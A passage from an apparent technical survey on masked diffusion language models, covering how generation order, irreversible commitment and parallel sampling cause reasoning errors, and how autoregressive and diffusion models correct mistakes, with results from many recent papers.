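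Models that can reopen positions avoid some of these errors, but they can still settle on bad text. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, an earlier version of the model, when limited to 48 passes, often began reasoning soundly and then repeated the same tokens. The model gave these repetitions very high probability, and the resulting low entropy triggered the stopping rule early. The final training stage largely fixed this.

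### Choosing which tokens to commit together

Several samplers try to avoid committing tokens that depend on each other in the same step. *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) states that, ideally, learning one token's value wouldn't change the probabilities for the others. Checking this token by token would take as many passes as writing the tokens one by one, so practical methods estimate it instead.

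*DAPD* (2026) uses the network's attention to indicate how strongly positions depend on one another, and fills positions together only if they have no direct link. *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a table of how much revealing each position is expected to change the prediction at every other position. *DOS* (2026) also uses dependencies to decide the order in which tokens are filled, because tokens that are safe to fill together can still be filled at the wrong time.

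Feng and colleagues use a simpler estimate, in which two positions are risky to commit together if they are close and both uncertain. They found that revealing a token changed the probability of the predicted token next to it by 0.115 on average, but changed that of a token 32 positions away by only 0.035.

They also tested whether the choice of positions alone affects accuracy. Starting from the same partly written solutions to 240 grade-school mathematics problems, they committed the same number of tokens by different rules, then finished every solution in the same way. Spreading the tokens out raised accuracy by 4.27 percentage points compared with committing the most confident ones, which tend to cluster. The advantage was 10.42 points when an eighth of the text was in place, disappeared at the halfway point and returned later. The full method raised accuracy by 4.9 to 7.4 points with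 32 passes, but it also withdraws some earlier tokens, so not all of that gain comes from coordination.

### Order, irreversibility and parallel sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* that if a model's probabilities were perfect and it drew one token at a time, every order would produce the same distribution of texts. Order affects errors only because real models are imperfect, and some tokens are harder for them to predict than others at a given point. An early mistake matters more than a later one because more of the text depends on it.

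They conclude that an imperfect model should generally write the tokens it is most certain of first. That advice assumes that certainty is a good guide to accuracy. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, LLaDA got 71.9% of mathematics problems right when it wrote from left to right and 51.9% when it chose positions by confidence, with the same number of passes. Dream got 78.2% right either way.

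| Source of error | Example | Would a perfect model avoid it? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Answering "No" before checking whether a number is prime | Yes | Writing the tokens that others depend on first |
| Irreversibility | Keeping "grew" after "no water" appears | Yes, if it wrote one token at a time | Withdrawing tokens, or retracting them in later text |
| Parallel sampling | "New Angeles" | No | Committing fewer or less dependent tokens per pass |

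Irreversibility determines how long a mistake can do harm, though it doesn't cause the first one. In the snowballing experiment, the order made GPT-4 answer before it had done the necessary work, and because it couldn't revise the wrong answer, that answer stayed in its context while it wrote the explanation. Left-to-right generation has no parallel-sampling errors because it samples only one token per pass. A plain masked model that fills many blanks at once is exposed to problems from order, irreversibility and parallel sampling. DiffusionGemma can undo some of the damage within a canvas, provided a later pass makes the model less certain of the wrong token.

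## When the answer is fixed before the reasoning

In the snowballing experiment, GPT-4 often went wrong because it answered before working anything out. A diffusion model can avoid this by filling in the reasoning first, even when the prompt puts the answer at the top. It can also make the same mistake when the answer comes last, by fixing the answer before it writes the reasoning above. Experiments have found both effects, and which one appears depends on where the prompt puts the answer, how the model was trained and how much space it has to write in.

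### Answers printed first

Yu and colleagues gave three models the same problems under two prompts, one asking for the reasoning first and the other for the answer first. The models were LLaDA, Dream and Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model of similar size. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school mathematics problems, putting the answer first lowered accuracy by 67% for Qwen, 46% for Dream and 2% for LLaDA.

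The paper calls these drops relative, but they look like percentage points. Qwen scored about 23% with the answer first, and adding 67 points gives 90%, close to its reasoning-first score on ReasonOrderQA, the researchers' own benchmark. Its relative loss would then be about 74%. LLaDA's losses weren't always negligible. On ReasonOrderQA, its score fell from 69.0% to 57.3%, a relative drop of 17%, while Qwen's fell from 91.8% to 29.4%, a relative drop of 68%.

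LLaDA's accuracy changed less than Qwen's between the two prompts, but Qwen was well ahead when it could reason first. On GSM8K, LLaDA got only about 55% right under either prompt, possibly because it did little reasoning under both. Yeom and colleagues got 52.8% from LLaDA on GSM8K when they switched off a setting that stops it from placing end-of-text markers too early. In 90.8% of those replies, it gave an answer with almost no reasoning first. Yu and colleagues don't mention this setting. If their LLaDA also skipped most of the reasoning, the two prompts would have produced much the same text, and the equal scores would be weak evidence about the effect of order.

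ReasonOrderQA is better evidence, because the researchers checked the working separately from the answer. Each of its 1,000 problems contains three or four numbers hidden in about 1,000 tokens of filler. The model must find the numbers and put them into a formula, which gets harder over four levels. The table gives LLaDA's results with the answer first and 256 denoising steps.

| Level | Formula | Step at which the answer is complete | The same, writing left to right | Accuracy |
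|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | X + Y + Z | 10.1 | 10.0 | over 95% |
| D2 | X + Y − Z | 12.8 | 10.1 | about 55% |
| D3 | (X + Y) × Z | 63.1 | 11.9 | about 35% |
| D4 | (X − Y × Z) × W | 203.1 | 13.4 | about 1% |

The sampler puts off tokens the model is uncertain about, so hard answers come later. LLaDA's average confidence in its answer tokens fell from about 0.99 at D1 to 0.55 at D4. Yu and colleagues argue that this delay helps the model get the answer right.

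Waiting doesn't guarantee a correct answer. LLaDA waited longest at D4, where it solved one of 109 problems. Waiting also accounts for only about 10 of the 28 points by which LLaDA beat Qwen when the answer came first. In that condition, LLaDA scored 57.3% with its usual sampler and Qwen scored 29.4%. When Yu and colleagues forced LLaDA to write from left to right, it had to fix the answer almost immediately, but it still scored 47.2%. It scored 51.1% when it filled in blanks at random. Yu and colleagues note that LLaDA predicts every blank in each pass even when it writes from left to right, so computation at later positions may help it with the answer.

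### When the answer doesn't wait

The delay disappears when the answer is as easy for the model as the working. At D2, finding the numbers and combining them are about equally hard for LLaDA. It committed to the answer after about 13 steps, and accuracy barely improved after step 20. At D3, the multiplication made the answer clearly harder than finding the numbers, and accuracy rose from about 25% at step 20 to about 35% at the end.

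A longer canvas also weakens the effect. With 64 positions, LLaDA's provisional text listed nearly all the hidden numbers within 4 to 11 steps, depending on the level. With 256 positions, this took 20 to 87 steps, and accuracy improved less afterwards. The slowest case was D1, where the answer was complete by step 10 but the list wasn't reliable until step 87. Over 95% of those answers were right, so LLaDA must have found and added the numbers inside the network, without writing them down first.

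Yu and colleagues' explanation assumes that a model gives low probability to an answer it hasn't worked out. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, show that this assumption can fail even in addition. In 2555 + 3442 the first digit of the sum is 5, but in 2555 + 3446 it is 6, because a carry from the last column passes through two columns that each add up to 9. A model that uses only nearby columns will be confident in 5 both times.

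In a test of 200 additions where the carry passes through 28 columns, LLaDA's base version got 8.5% of the sums wrong when it started with the digits it was most confident about. With the same weights, it got them all right when it worked from right to left, as people do on paper.

Some training methods make the problem worse by training the model on the order its own confidence produces. Kim and No trained a small model this way, and its error rate on the longest carries was 9.2%, against 0.8% for a model trained with random masking. In 751 cases, the first model wrote the digit that receives the carry before any of the digits the carry passes through. Each time, it guessed the carry from the receiving digit's own column, and that digit was correct in the 441 cases where the guess was right and wrong in the other 310.

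### Answers printed last but fixed first

Most prompts ask for the reasoning before the answer, so letting a model generate text in any order can do harm. Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* that masked diffusion models often filled in a wrong answer and then wrote a rationale for it. Yeom and colleagues measured how often the answer comes first and how much harm this does. They tested LLaDA, Dream and LLaDA-1.5, a further-trained version of LLaDA. All three are plain masked models, so unlike DiffusionGemma, they can't change an answer once they have committed to it.

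For each reply, they took the median step at which the answer's tokens committed and the median step for the reasoning tokens printed ahead of it, both as a share of the whole run. The order gap is

g = t(answer) − t(reasoning).

If g is negative, the reply is answer-first. For the competition problems mentioned earlier, from the MATH-500 set, LLaDA's typical times give a g of about −0.27. The paper also measures backfill, the share of reasoning positions that commit after the answer. If 150 of a reply's 200 reasoning tokens commit after the answer, its backfill is 75%.

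Their remedy, frontier gating, lets the sampler commit tokens only near the leftmost remaining blank. With the default width of 16, if the leftmost blank is at position 40, the sampler can fill only positions 40 to 55. The model still reads and scores the whole canvas, because the gating restricts only where the sampler can commit tokens.

On 1,069 GSM8K questions, LLaDA gave these results:

| Prompt | Free order | Frontier gating | Answer-first replies in free order |
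|---|---|---|---|
| Specifies only how to state the answer | 76.9% | 82.5% | 15.9% |
| Adds "Let's think step by step" | 74.3% | 83.2% | 24.5% |

Gating helped under both prompts, and it helped 3.3 points more when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning (1.5 to 5.1; all intervals from this paper are 90%). In an earlier run on 247 questions, the difference was 7.7 points (3.6 to 11.7). In free order, asking LLaDA to think step by step, a standard way to improve a model's reasoning, lowered accuracy by 2.6 points (0.8 to 4.4). It also made LLaDA more likely to fix the answer before the reasoning.

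When LLaDA answered wrongly in free order under the simpler prompt, gating corrected 59.5% of the answer-first replies and 16.4% of the others. This is consistent with early answers causing errors but doesn't prove it, because the questions that lead to early answers may differ in other ways.

On MATH-500, with 512 positions, gating raised LLaDA's accuracy by 8.1 points (3.6 to 12.6). When Yeom and colleagues varied the width from 1 to 128, the timing of the answer changed, but accuracy stayed about the same and was always higher than with free order. Delaying the answer further therefore doesn't steadily improve accuracy, and most of the benefit seems to come from preventing the model from committing to very distant positions.

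### Delaying only the answer

Gating changes the order of the whole reply, so it can't isolate the effect of when the answer is filled in. Yeom and colleagues tested this with 640 GSM8K questions converted to multiple choice. They started each canvas with 280 blanks for the reasoning, the words "Final answer:" and one blank for the letter A, B, C or D. In one condition, the sampler couldn't fill the answer blank until step 140, halfway through the run.

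Blocking any position makes the sampler fill others instead, and that alone might change accuracy. For comparison, they therefore blocked a reasoning token until the same step, choosing the one that would otherwise have been committed at nearly the same time as the answer, typically one step apart. The two conditions thus delay different tokens over about the same steps. If anything, the reasoning delay disturbed the process more. On LLaDA, it displaced a median of 115 of the sampler's choices, compared with 81.5 for the answer delay.

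| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Answer minus reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | +2.5 points (1.1 to 4.1) |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | +2.2 points (0.6 to 3.9) |
| Dream | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | +13.9 points (11.1 to 16.7) |

This is the best evidence that fixing an answer early causes errors. Dream gained the most partly because it had the most room to improve, and nobody has explained why it did so badly on this task. The control also matches the tokens' timing but not their influence, so delaying some other important token, such as a key intermediate result, might help just as much.

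These numbers are hard to generalise to ordinary replies because the answer had a reserved blank. Its position was fixed from the start, and the model had only one letter to choose. LLaDA filled the blank 2% of the way through the run, compared with 23% for its answers on MATH-500. For Dream, the figures were 0.7% and 42%. In free-form text, the model first has to determine where the answer will go. The result applies most directly to forms and other layouts with a fixed slot for the answer.

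Reserving a place for the answer in advance doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. When Horvitz and colleagues did this with LLaDA, its accuracy rose from 76.6% to 79.4% on GSM8K and hardly changed on MATH-500.

### Free order and the range of solutions

So far the question has been whether one reply is correct. Ni and colleagues asked whether a model can find a correct solution at all if it gets many attempts. This matters for reinforcement learning, which can only reward solutions that the model produces. They used a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c out of n sampled solutions to a problem are correct,

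pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

With 2 correct solutions out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%. Pass@5 is high when a model makes varied attempts, even if most fail.

They compared LLaDA's usual order, in which it fills in confident tokens first within blocks of 32, with strict left-to-right writing:

| Benchmark | Pass@1, free | Pass@1, left to right | Pass@128, free | Pass@128, left to right |
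|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6% | 78.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| MATH-500 | 30.4% | 27.9% | 71.4% | 75.6% |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.7% | 34.9% | 67.1% | 78.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 40.5% | 34.5% | 67.1% | 83.0% |

Free order was better with one attempt and worse with 128. With 1,024 attempts on HumanEval, LLaDA solved 35 problems (21.3%) only when it wrote from left to right, and one (0.6%) only in free order. Ni and colleagues also varied the block size on HumanEval, starting from blocks of one token, which force left-to-right order. Pass@k fell steadily as the blocks grew, at 8, 32 and 128 attempts. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) describes the same trade-off between the quality of a single answer and the range of answers across many attempts.

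Ni and colleagues trace the problem to connectives such as "therefore", "thus" and "since". The model is often uncertain which to use, because the argument could go in several directions from there. A left-to-right model has to choose a connective before it continues. In free order, LLaDA tends to skip the connective, write the easier text that follows and then return. By then only one connective fits, so the choice no longer affects where the argument goes. Ni and colleagues call this loss of uncertainty "entropy degradation". The average entropy of all tokens was about the same in both orders, but at these connectives it was much lower in free order.

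JustGRPO trains LLaDA with reinforcement learning while making it write strictly from left to right. For each question, the model produces a group of solutions, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. This raised LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 78.6% to 89.1%, while training with a fixed random order raised it to only 82.2%. After left-to-right training, the model could still fill in several tokens per pass.

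Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*, offer a different explanation for the narrower range. LLaDA's usual sampler draws a token for every blank and keeps the one with the highest probability. An unusual token survives only if no other blank has produced a more probable one. Suppose that the likeliest token has probability c at every blank and that m blanks are competing. The chance that the sampler keeps a less likely token is then

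(1 − c)ᵐ.

With c = 0.5 and ten blanks, this happens about once in 1,000 steps, although half the tokens drawn are less likely ones.

The alternative is to choose the most confident position first, then draw a token there and keep it. Jeon and colleagues compared the two rules in LLaDA at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. With a single block of 128 positions, the usual rule kept a token other than the most likely one 0.7% of the time, compared with 37.6% for the alternative. The alternative still leaves uncertain words until later, yet its pass@k was close to that of left-to-right generation for up to 64 attempts. Postponing the connectives therefore can't be the main reason that free order found fewer solutions.

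This also fits the block-size results, because larger blocks give the sampler more blanks to choose from. It may explain the pass@1 results too, since a sampler that discards unlikely tokens will usually do better on a single attempt. Ni and colleagues tried two other ways of ranking positions. Both came closer to left-to-right writing but didn't match it, so entropy degradation may still have some effect.

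Free order can widen the range of solutions a model finds. Jeon and colleagues had LLaDA fill its most uncertain position first and then continue with the alternative rule. On HumanEval, 64 attempts solved 69.7% of the problems that a single attempt missed, compared with 54.5% for left-to-right writing. The same change in JustGRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 81.05% to 83.17% with equal training compute.

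### Puzzles without a reading order

A Sudoku player looks for a square that the given digits already determine, fills it in and uses it to find the next. The best sequence differs from puzzle to puzzle, so no fixed order, such as left to right, suits them all.

*Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared a 6-million-parameter masked diffusion model trained on Sudoku with 42-million-parameter autoregressive models. One of the autoregressive models also learned from examples showing a good order for each puzzle.

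| Method | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, no order taught | 9.73% | not reported |
| Autoregressive, order taught | 87.18% | 32.57% |
| Diffusion, random order | 6.88% | 3.62% |
| Diffusion, highest probability first | 18.51% | 9.44% |
| Diffusion, largest margin first | 89.49% | 49.88% |

The margin is the difference in probability between the two most likely digits in a square. Suppose one square has 7 at 52% and 3 at 48%, and another has 5 at 50% and five other digits at 10% each. Ranking by probability picks the first square, although its two digits are almost equally likely, while ranking by margin picks the second. On Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, both rules reached about 98%, against 91.17% for an autoregressive model that had learned the order.

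The diffusion model did best without being taught an order, but the order it uses isn't necessarily the one people would choose. In *Scheduling Thoughts*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a Sudoku model with 1 billion parameters. It solved 62.7% of puzzles in random order, 76.6% in an expert's order and 82.0% with the highest probability first. Accuracy rose to 91.8% when they trained a small extra network to pick the order in which the model gave correct solutions the highest probability. But after the main model had been trained on a fixed order, accuracy was 97.8% with the expert's order and 97.5% with the learned one. An order that seems logical may therefore fail only because the model hasn't been trained on it.

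In Sudoku, a confident digit is usually one that the rest of the grid already determines, so confidence is a good guide to which digit to fill in next. Confidence is not a good guide in long addition, because a digit can look certain before the carry that determines it is known. Ordinary mathematics problems seem to lie between the two. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a learned generation order raised LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 64% to 76%, but left-to-right generation was competitive when replies were short.

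### Why the results differ

Training history accounts for much of the contrast between LLaDA and Dream. Dream began as an autoregressive model and still writes mostly from left to right. It therefore commits early to an answer printed first, as Qwen does, and late to an answer printed last. This explains its large loss in Yu and colleagues' experiment and its low backfill in Yeom and colleagues'. LLaDA learned to fill in blanks in any order, which limits its loss when the answer comes first but makes backfill more likely when the answer comes last. Training history may not be the whole explanation, because the two models also differ in their data and architecture, and Dream too committed early when it had a reserved blank.

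The length of the canvas matters most for LLaDA. Yeom and colleagues repeated the MATH-500 test with several lengths:

| Model | Positions | Backfill in free order | Gain from frontier gating, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 256 | 80% | +9.3 (4.9 to 13.8) |
| LLaDA | 512 | 77% | +8.1 (3.6 to 12.6) |
| LLaDA | 768 | 46% | +1.2 (−2.0 to 4.5) |
| LLaDA | 1,024 | 2% | +0.4 (−3.2 to 4.0) |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 256 | 84% | +13.0 (8.1 to 17.8) |
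| LLaDA-1.5 | 512 | 80% | +6.9 (2.0 to 11.7) |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 1,024 | 6% | +4.9 (1.2 to 8.5) |
| Dream | 256 | 2% | +3.2 (0.4 to 6.1) |
| Dream | 512 | 2% | +2.4 (−0.8 to 5.7) |
| Dream | 1,024 | 1% | +5.3 (2.4 to 8.5) |

On a short canvas, LLaDA fixes the answer early and fills most of the remaining space with text that can no longer change it. With gating, it uses that space before answering. LLaDA scored 29.6% with gating and 256 positions, slightly more than its 27.5% in free order with 512. Dream's gain at 1,024 positions has a different cause. In free order, 54 of its replies filled the whole canvas, and all of them were wrong. Without those replies, the gain falls to 1.0 point, with an interval that includes zero.

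Yu and colleagues found that LLaDA was less accurate with a canvas of 256 positions than with 64, which seems to contradict this. But their problems need little writing, so the extra blanks mainly made it harder for the model to rank its tokens, whereas MATH-500 solutions can use the space.

"Free order" also means different things in these papers. Ni and colleagues let LLaDA choose positions only within blocks of 32, while Yeom and colleagues let it choose among all 512. In the run on 247 GSM8K questions with the simpler prompt, accuracy was 84.2% with blocks of 32, 84.6% with frontier gating and 77.7% with free order across all 512 positions. Ni and colleagues' free order is therefore closer to Yeom and colleagues' remedy than to the problem it addresses. For a single answer, letting the model choose the order within small blocks seems to do no harm and may help, while letting it fill in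 the end of the text early lowers accuracy.

A harder problem can delay the answer and delay the reasoning even more, so two findings that appear to conflict can both be true. Yu and colleagues timed the answer from the start of the run and found that answers to harder problems come later. Yeom and colleagues timed it against the reasoning and found that harder problems produce more answer-first replies, from 36.4% at the easiest level of MATH-500 to 92.2% at the hardest.

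Programs have no short answer that a model could fix separately from the working. Frontier gating lowered LLaDA's accuracy by 1.2 points on HumanEval and 0.4 on MBPP, but neither change is distinguishable from zero. *From Interface to Inference* (2026) found that masked models' programs use much the same algorithms whether the models fill in confident tokens first or write strictly from left to right.

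## Correcting errors by writing more

An autoregressive model can't erase a wrong step, but it can retract it in later text. It writes something like "Wait, that isn't right", works the step out again and continues. The correction works if the text after it uses the new result instead of the old one. Gemma 4's correction in the earlier arithmetic example came too late to change the answer at the top of the reply. A reasoning model gives its final answer after the reasoning, so that answer can use the corrected result.

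### Noticing, locating and repairing

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, splits self-correction into three tasks: the model judges whether its own solution is wrong (detection), finds the first wrong step (localization) and produces a solution with the right answer (correction). The model must also leave correct solutions alone, but Li didn't measure this because the experiment used only wrong ones.

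Suppose a model gets a share a of its problems right. On review, it fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

f(1 − a) − s·a.

A model that is 95% accurate before reviewing its answers has 19 right answers for every wrong one. The review raises accuracy only if the fraction of wrong answers it corrects is more than 19 times the fraction of right answers it spoils.

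### The negative result of 2023

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied "intrinsic" self-correction, in which the model gets no outside feedback. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. A second condition, taken from earlier papers that had reported gains, used an answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

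| Model and benchmark | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not reported |

When an answer key determines which answers get revised, the model doesn't have to find its own errors, and its right answers are never changed. On multiple-choice questions such as those in CommonSenseQA, even random guessing would then look like self-correction. Without the key, the models often replaced right answers with wrong ones, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge their own reasoning.

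Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) came to a similar view in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* by testing separately whether models could find mistakes and whether they could correct them. Models were poor at finding mistakes, but their results improved when the researchers told them where the mistake was.

Li's results are harder to explain this way. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%. GPT-3.5 may call most solutions wrong, and Claude may have fixed errors without noticing them, by solving the problem again. When the models first guessed where the error was and used that guess as a hint, their correction rates fell to 15% and 13%. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but the third, DeepSeek, improved from 5 corrections to 8 out of 30.

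### Training models to correct themselves

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported an early success without outside feedback. After training, the model scored 4.4 percentage points higher on its second attempt at competition mathematics problems than on its first. The share of wrong answers it fixed rose from 9.5% to 14.5%. The share of right answers it spoiled changed more, falling from 15.8% to 1.4%.

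Reinforcement learning has also made written corrections common in reasoning models. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) counted words such as "wait" and "hold on" in training data. The median example contained none in five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, but 30 in one dataset written by reasoning models and 170 in another.

Tsui also tested whether models miss errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't react to errors in their own text. The same wrong solution appeared either in the user's message or as the beginning of the model's own reply. The "blind spot" is

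1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is its own instead of the user's. A drop from 80% to 20%, for example, is a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training, while reasoning models had little or none. In one example, a model corrected a user who said that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply began with the same statement, it stopped there.

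Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from a reasoning dataset reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. This change raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, almost as high as that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

Every item in this test contained an error, so writing "Wait" was always appropriate. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tried a similar prompt on both right and wrong answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered mathematics problems and was then told to reconsider. Its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 pairs of answers, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong, so the model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and replaced about 23% of its right answers with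 wrong ones. Accuracy rose because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that was right more than about half the time would have lost accuracy.

Planted errors also differ from natural ones. When Tsui showed models errors that they had made and left uncorrected, but presented the errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have missed many of the others because they lacked the knowledge to recognise them. Reasoning does not remove all of a model's leniency towards its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models, including reasoning models, rate an identical output as more correct when it is presented as theirs.

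### Recovery in 2026

Even with reasoning, a model rarely corrects a wrong answer once it has settled on it. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) repeatedly probed two models for their current answer while they reasoned, then let them write another 256 tokens. If a wrong answer had stayed the same across recent probes, Qwen3 corrected it in 10.3% of continuations and a DeepSeek model in 5.4%. If fewer than half the recent probes had given the current wrong answer, the rates were 31.3% and 27.9%. Longer continuations might allow more corrections.

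AI agents face a harder problem, because their mistakes change things outside the text. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. They had 12 models continue from just after each error, with different amounts of help. Most runs continued another model's work, so the results cover inherited errors as well as a model's own.

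| Help given | Runs that corrected the error (of 1,437) |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| Told that an earlier action was wrong | 33 |
| Told which action was wrong | 33 |
| Given a repair plan | 151 |

The models did little better when told where the error was, whereas this information helped in Tyen and colleagues' tests. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, the best model overall, whose correction rate on customer-service tasks rose with each level of help, from 24% to 42%. It made a complete recovery, which also required finishing the task, in 16% of its runs unaided and 27% with a plan.

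These totals understate what the models can do, because 15 of the errors were impossible to fix and the researchers knew of no fix for another 57. On the customer-service and function-calling errors with a known fix, the best model recovered completely in 54% of its runs with a plan.

### Autoregressive models that can delete

Autoregressive models, like diffusion models, can revise their text. *SequenceMatch* (2023) gave an autoregressive model a backspace, which removes the last token and returns the network to its earlier state. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), a model that has begun an unsafe reply can produce a reset token and start again. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, use a more precise command that deletes a chosen number of tokens, and their training penalises unnecessary deletions.

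The reset token and Sel and colleagues' command hide the discarded text from the user but leave it in the model's input. There it can help the model avoid repeating the mistake, but it can also continue to influence what the model writes.

Diab (2026) goes further in *Reviser*, with a model that writes by moving a cursor and inserting or deleting tokens. Each action is one ordinary next-token prediction, and the model reads its history of actions, including the tokens it has deleted. In the training data, Diab sometimes inserted a wrong token, then deleted it and inserted the right one. The training rewarded the model for removing the wrong token, but not for predicting it.

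The resulting model had a 0.85 to 0.87 probability of deleting a token that repeated the previous one, and a 0.01 to 0.04 probability of deleting a correct token. It rarely detected plausible wrong words, even though it could delete them. It needed 1.2 to 1.5 actions per token kept, which is far less computation than diffusion models usually need. However, two of three AI judges preferred the text of an ordinary autoregressive model of the same size. Diab's models have only 100 and 300 million parameters.

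Training on failures can matter more than the delete command. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) had models find a path through a graph they couldn't see in full. A model trained only on correct paths succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 76.5% for one trained on failed branches with explicit returns to an earlier choice. In 47.7% of its returns, the second model went back to exactly the choice that had caused the failure.

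### What corrections cost

Written corrections make the reasoning longer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. Reflections, meaning the text after the first complete answer, took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. More than 90% of reflections kept the same answer or restated a right answer in a different form, and generally fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These figures exclude corrections to intermediate steps before the first answer, which may be more useful.

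Examples with many reflections still made good training data. Models trained on solutions with six candidate answers scored about 4 points higher than models trained on solutions with one, but nearly all of the gain came from getting the first answer right more often.

The abandoned error also stays in the context, where it takes up space and can mislead the model again. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) trains an autoregressive model to label each reasoning step with one of a fixed set of slots. When the model reuses a slot, the older step in that slot drops out of its context. This lets the model discard a failed attempt, but it can no longer consult that attempt.

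### What a written "wait" tells a reader

A written correction lets a reader see the error, the retraction and often the reason for it. A delete command can hide all of this from the user, unless the developer keeps a log. But when a model writes "wait", the word is useful evidence only if the model's reasoning really changes at that point.

Writing more does not always correct errors. *Oops, Wait* (2026) compares uses of "wait" before and after a jump in the probability of the answer. The earlier ones tend to reconsider or extend the reasoning, while the later ones mostly check or restate a solution the model already has. Reflection on request can be even less substantive. In *ReFlect* (2026), models had to review their work at regular intervals, and over 90% of the reviews were stock statements that nothing was wrong. The reviews changed the answer in 1 of 60 runs with a Qwen model and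 in none of 60 with a Llama model.

Even when a model really changes its approach, it usually doesn't succeed. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found such changes in about 6% of more than a million reasoning traces. On mathematics problems, their small Qwen model was right in 14% of traces with a change and 33% of those without. The gap shrank to about 8 percentage points when they compared attempts at the same problem. A model may change approach because an attempt is already going badly, so this doesn't show that the change did harm. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) looked only at traces in which something had gone wrong and found a recovery rate 39 percentage points higher in those with self-correction, though this is also only an association.

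*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) provides better evidence that "wait" can reflect something inside the model. The researchers had Qwen3-8B process conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule, and compared the model's activations before and after the assistant satisfied the rule. The difference gave them a signal of whether the model is on the right track. On competition mathematics problems, this signal dropped sharply just before the model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "actually". Artificially raising the signal made the model backtrack less, and lowering it made the model backtrack more.

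The signal measures confidence, which can be misplaced, and outside cues can also make a model write words such as "wait" and "mistake". *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) inserted tokens indicating how well a model's reasoning was going. Depending on the condition, such words appeared in 3.8% or 46.7% of a Qwen model's continuations, and in 17.3% or 92.3% of a Llama model's. Whether the later steps use a different result is therefore better evidence of a correction than the words are.

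A model can also recover from an error without writing a retraction. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors in the reasoning of several models. On grade-school problems, DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters left the reasoning wrong but gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the reasoning in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it in 42.7% of cases, and in 81.9% on harder problems. Without planted errors, at most 1.9% of replies reached the right answer despite wrong reasoning, partly because the reasoning was seldom wrong.

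## Correcting errors by replacing tokens

When an autoregressive model retracts a wrong step, the step stays in the text. A diffusion model could instead replace the wrong token with the right one, so that later text builds on the corrected version, but the finished text then has no record of the error. Besides being allowed to change tokens, the model has to find the ones that need changing and predict better replacements. Ordinary masked diffusion training teaches neither skill.

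### Why revision isn't automatic

A few lines of code would let a plain masked sampler change positions it has already filled, but the network's outputs at those positions would provide little basis for choosing the changes. Training scores the network only on the blanks, and every visible token in a training text is the original one, so the network is never trained to detect or replace a wrong token.

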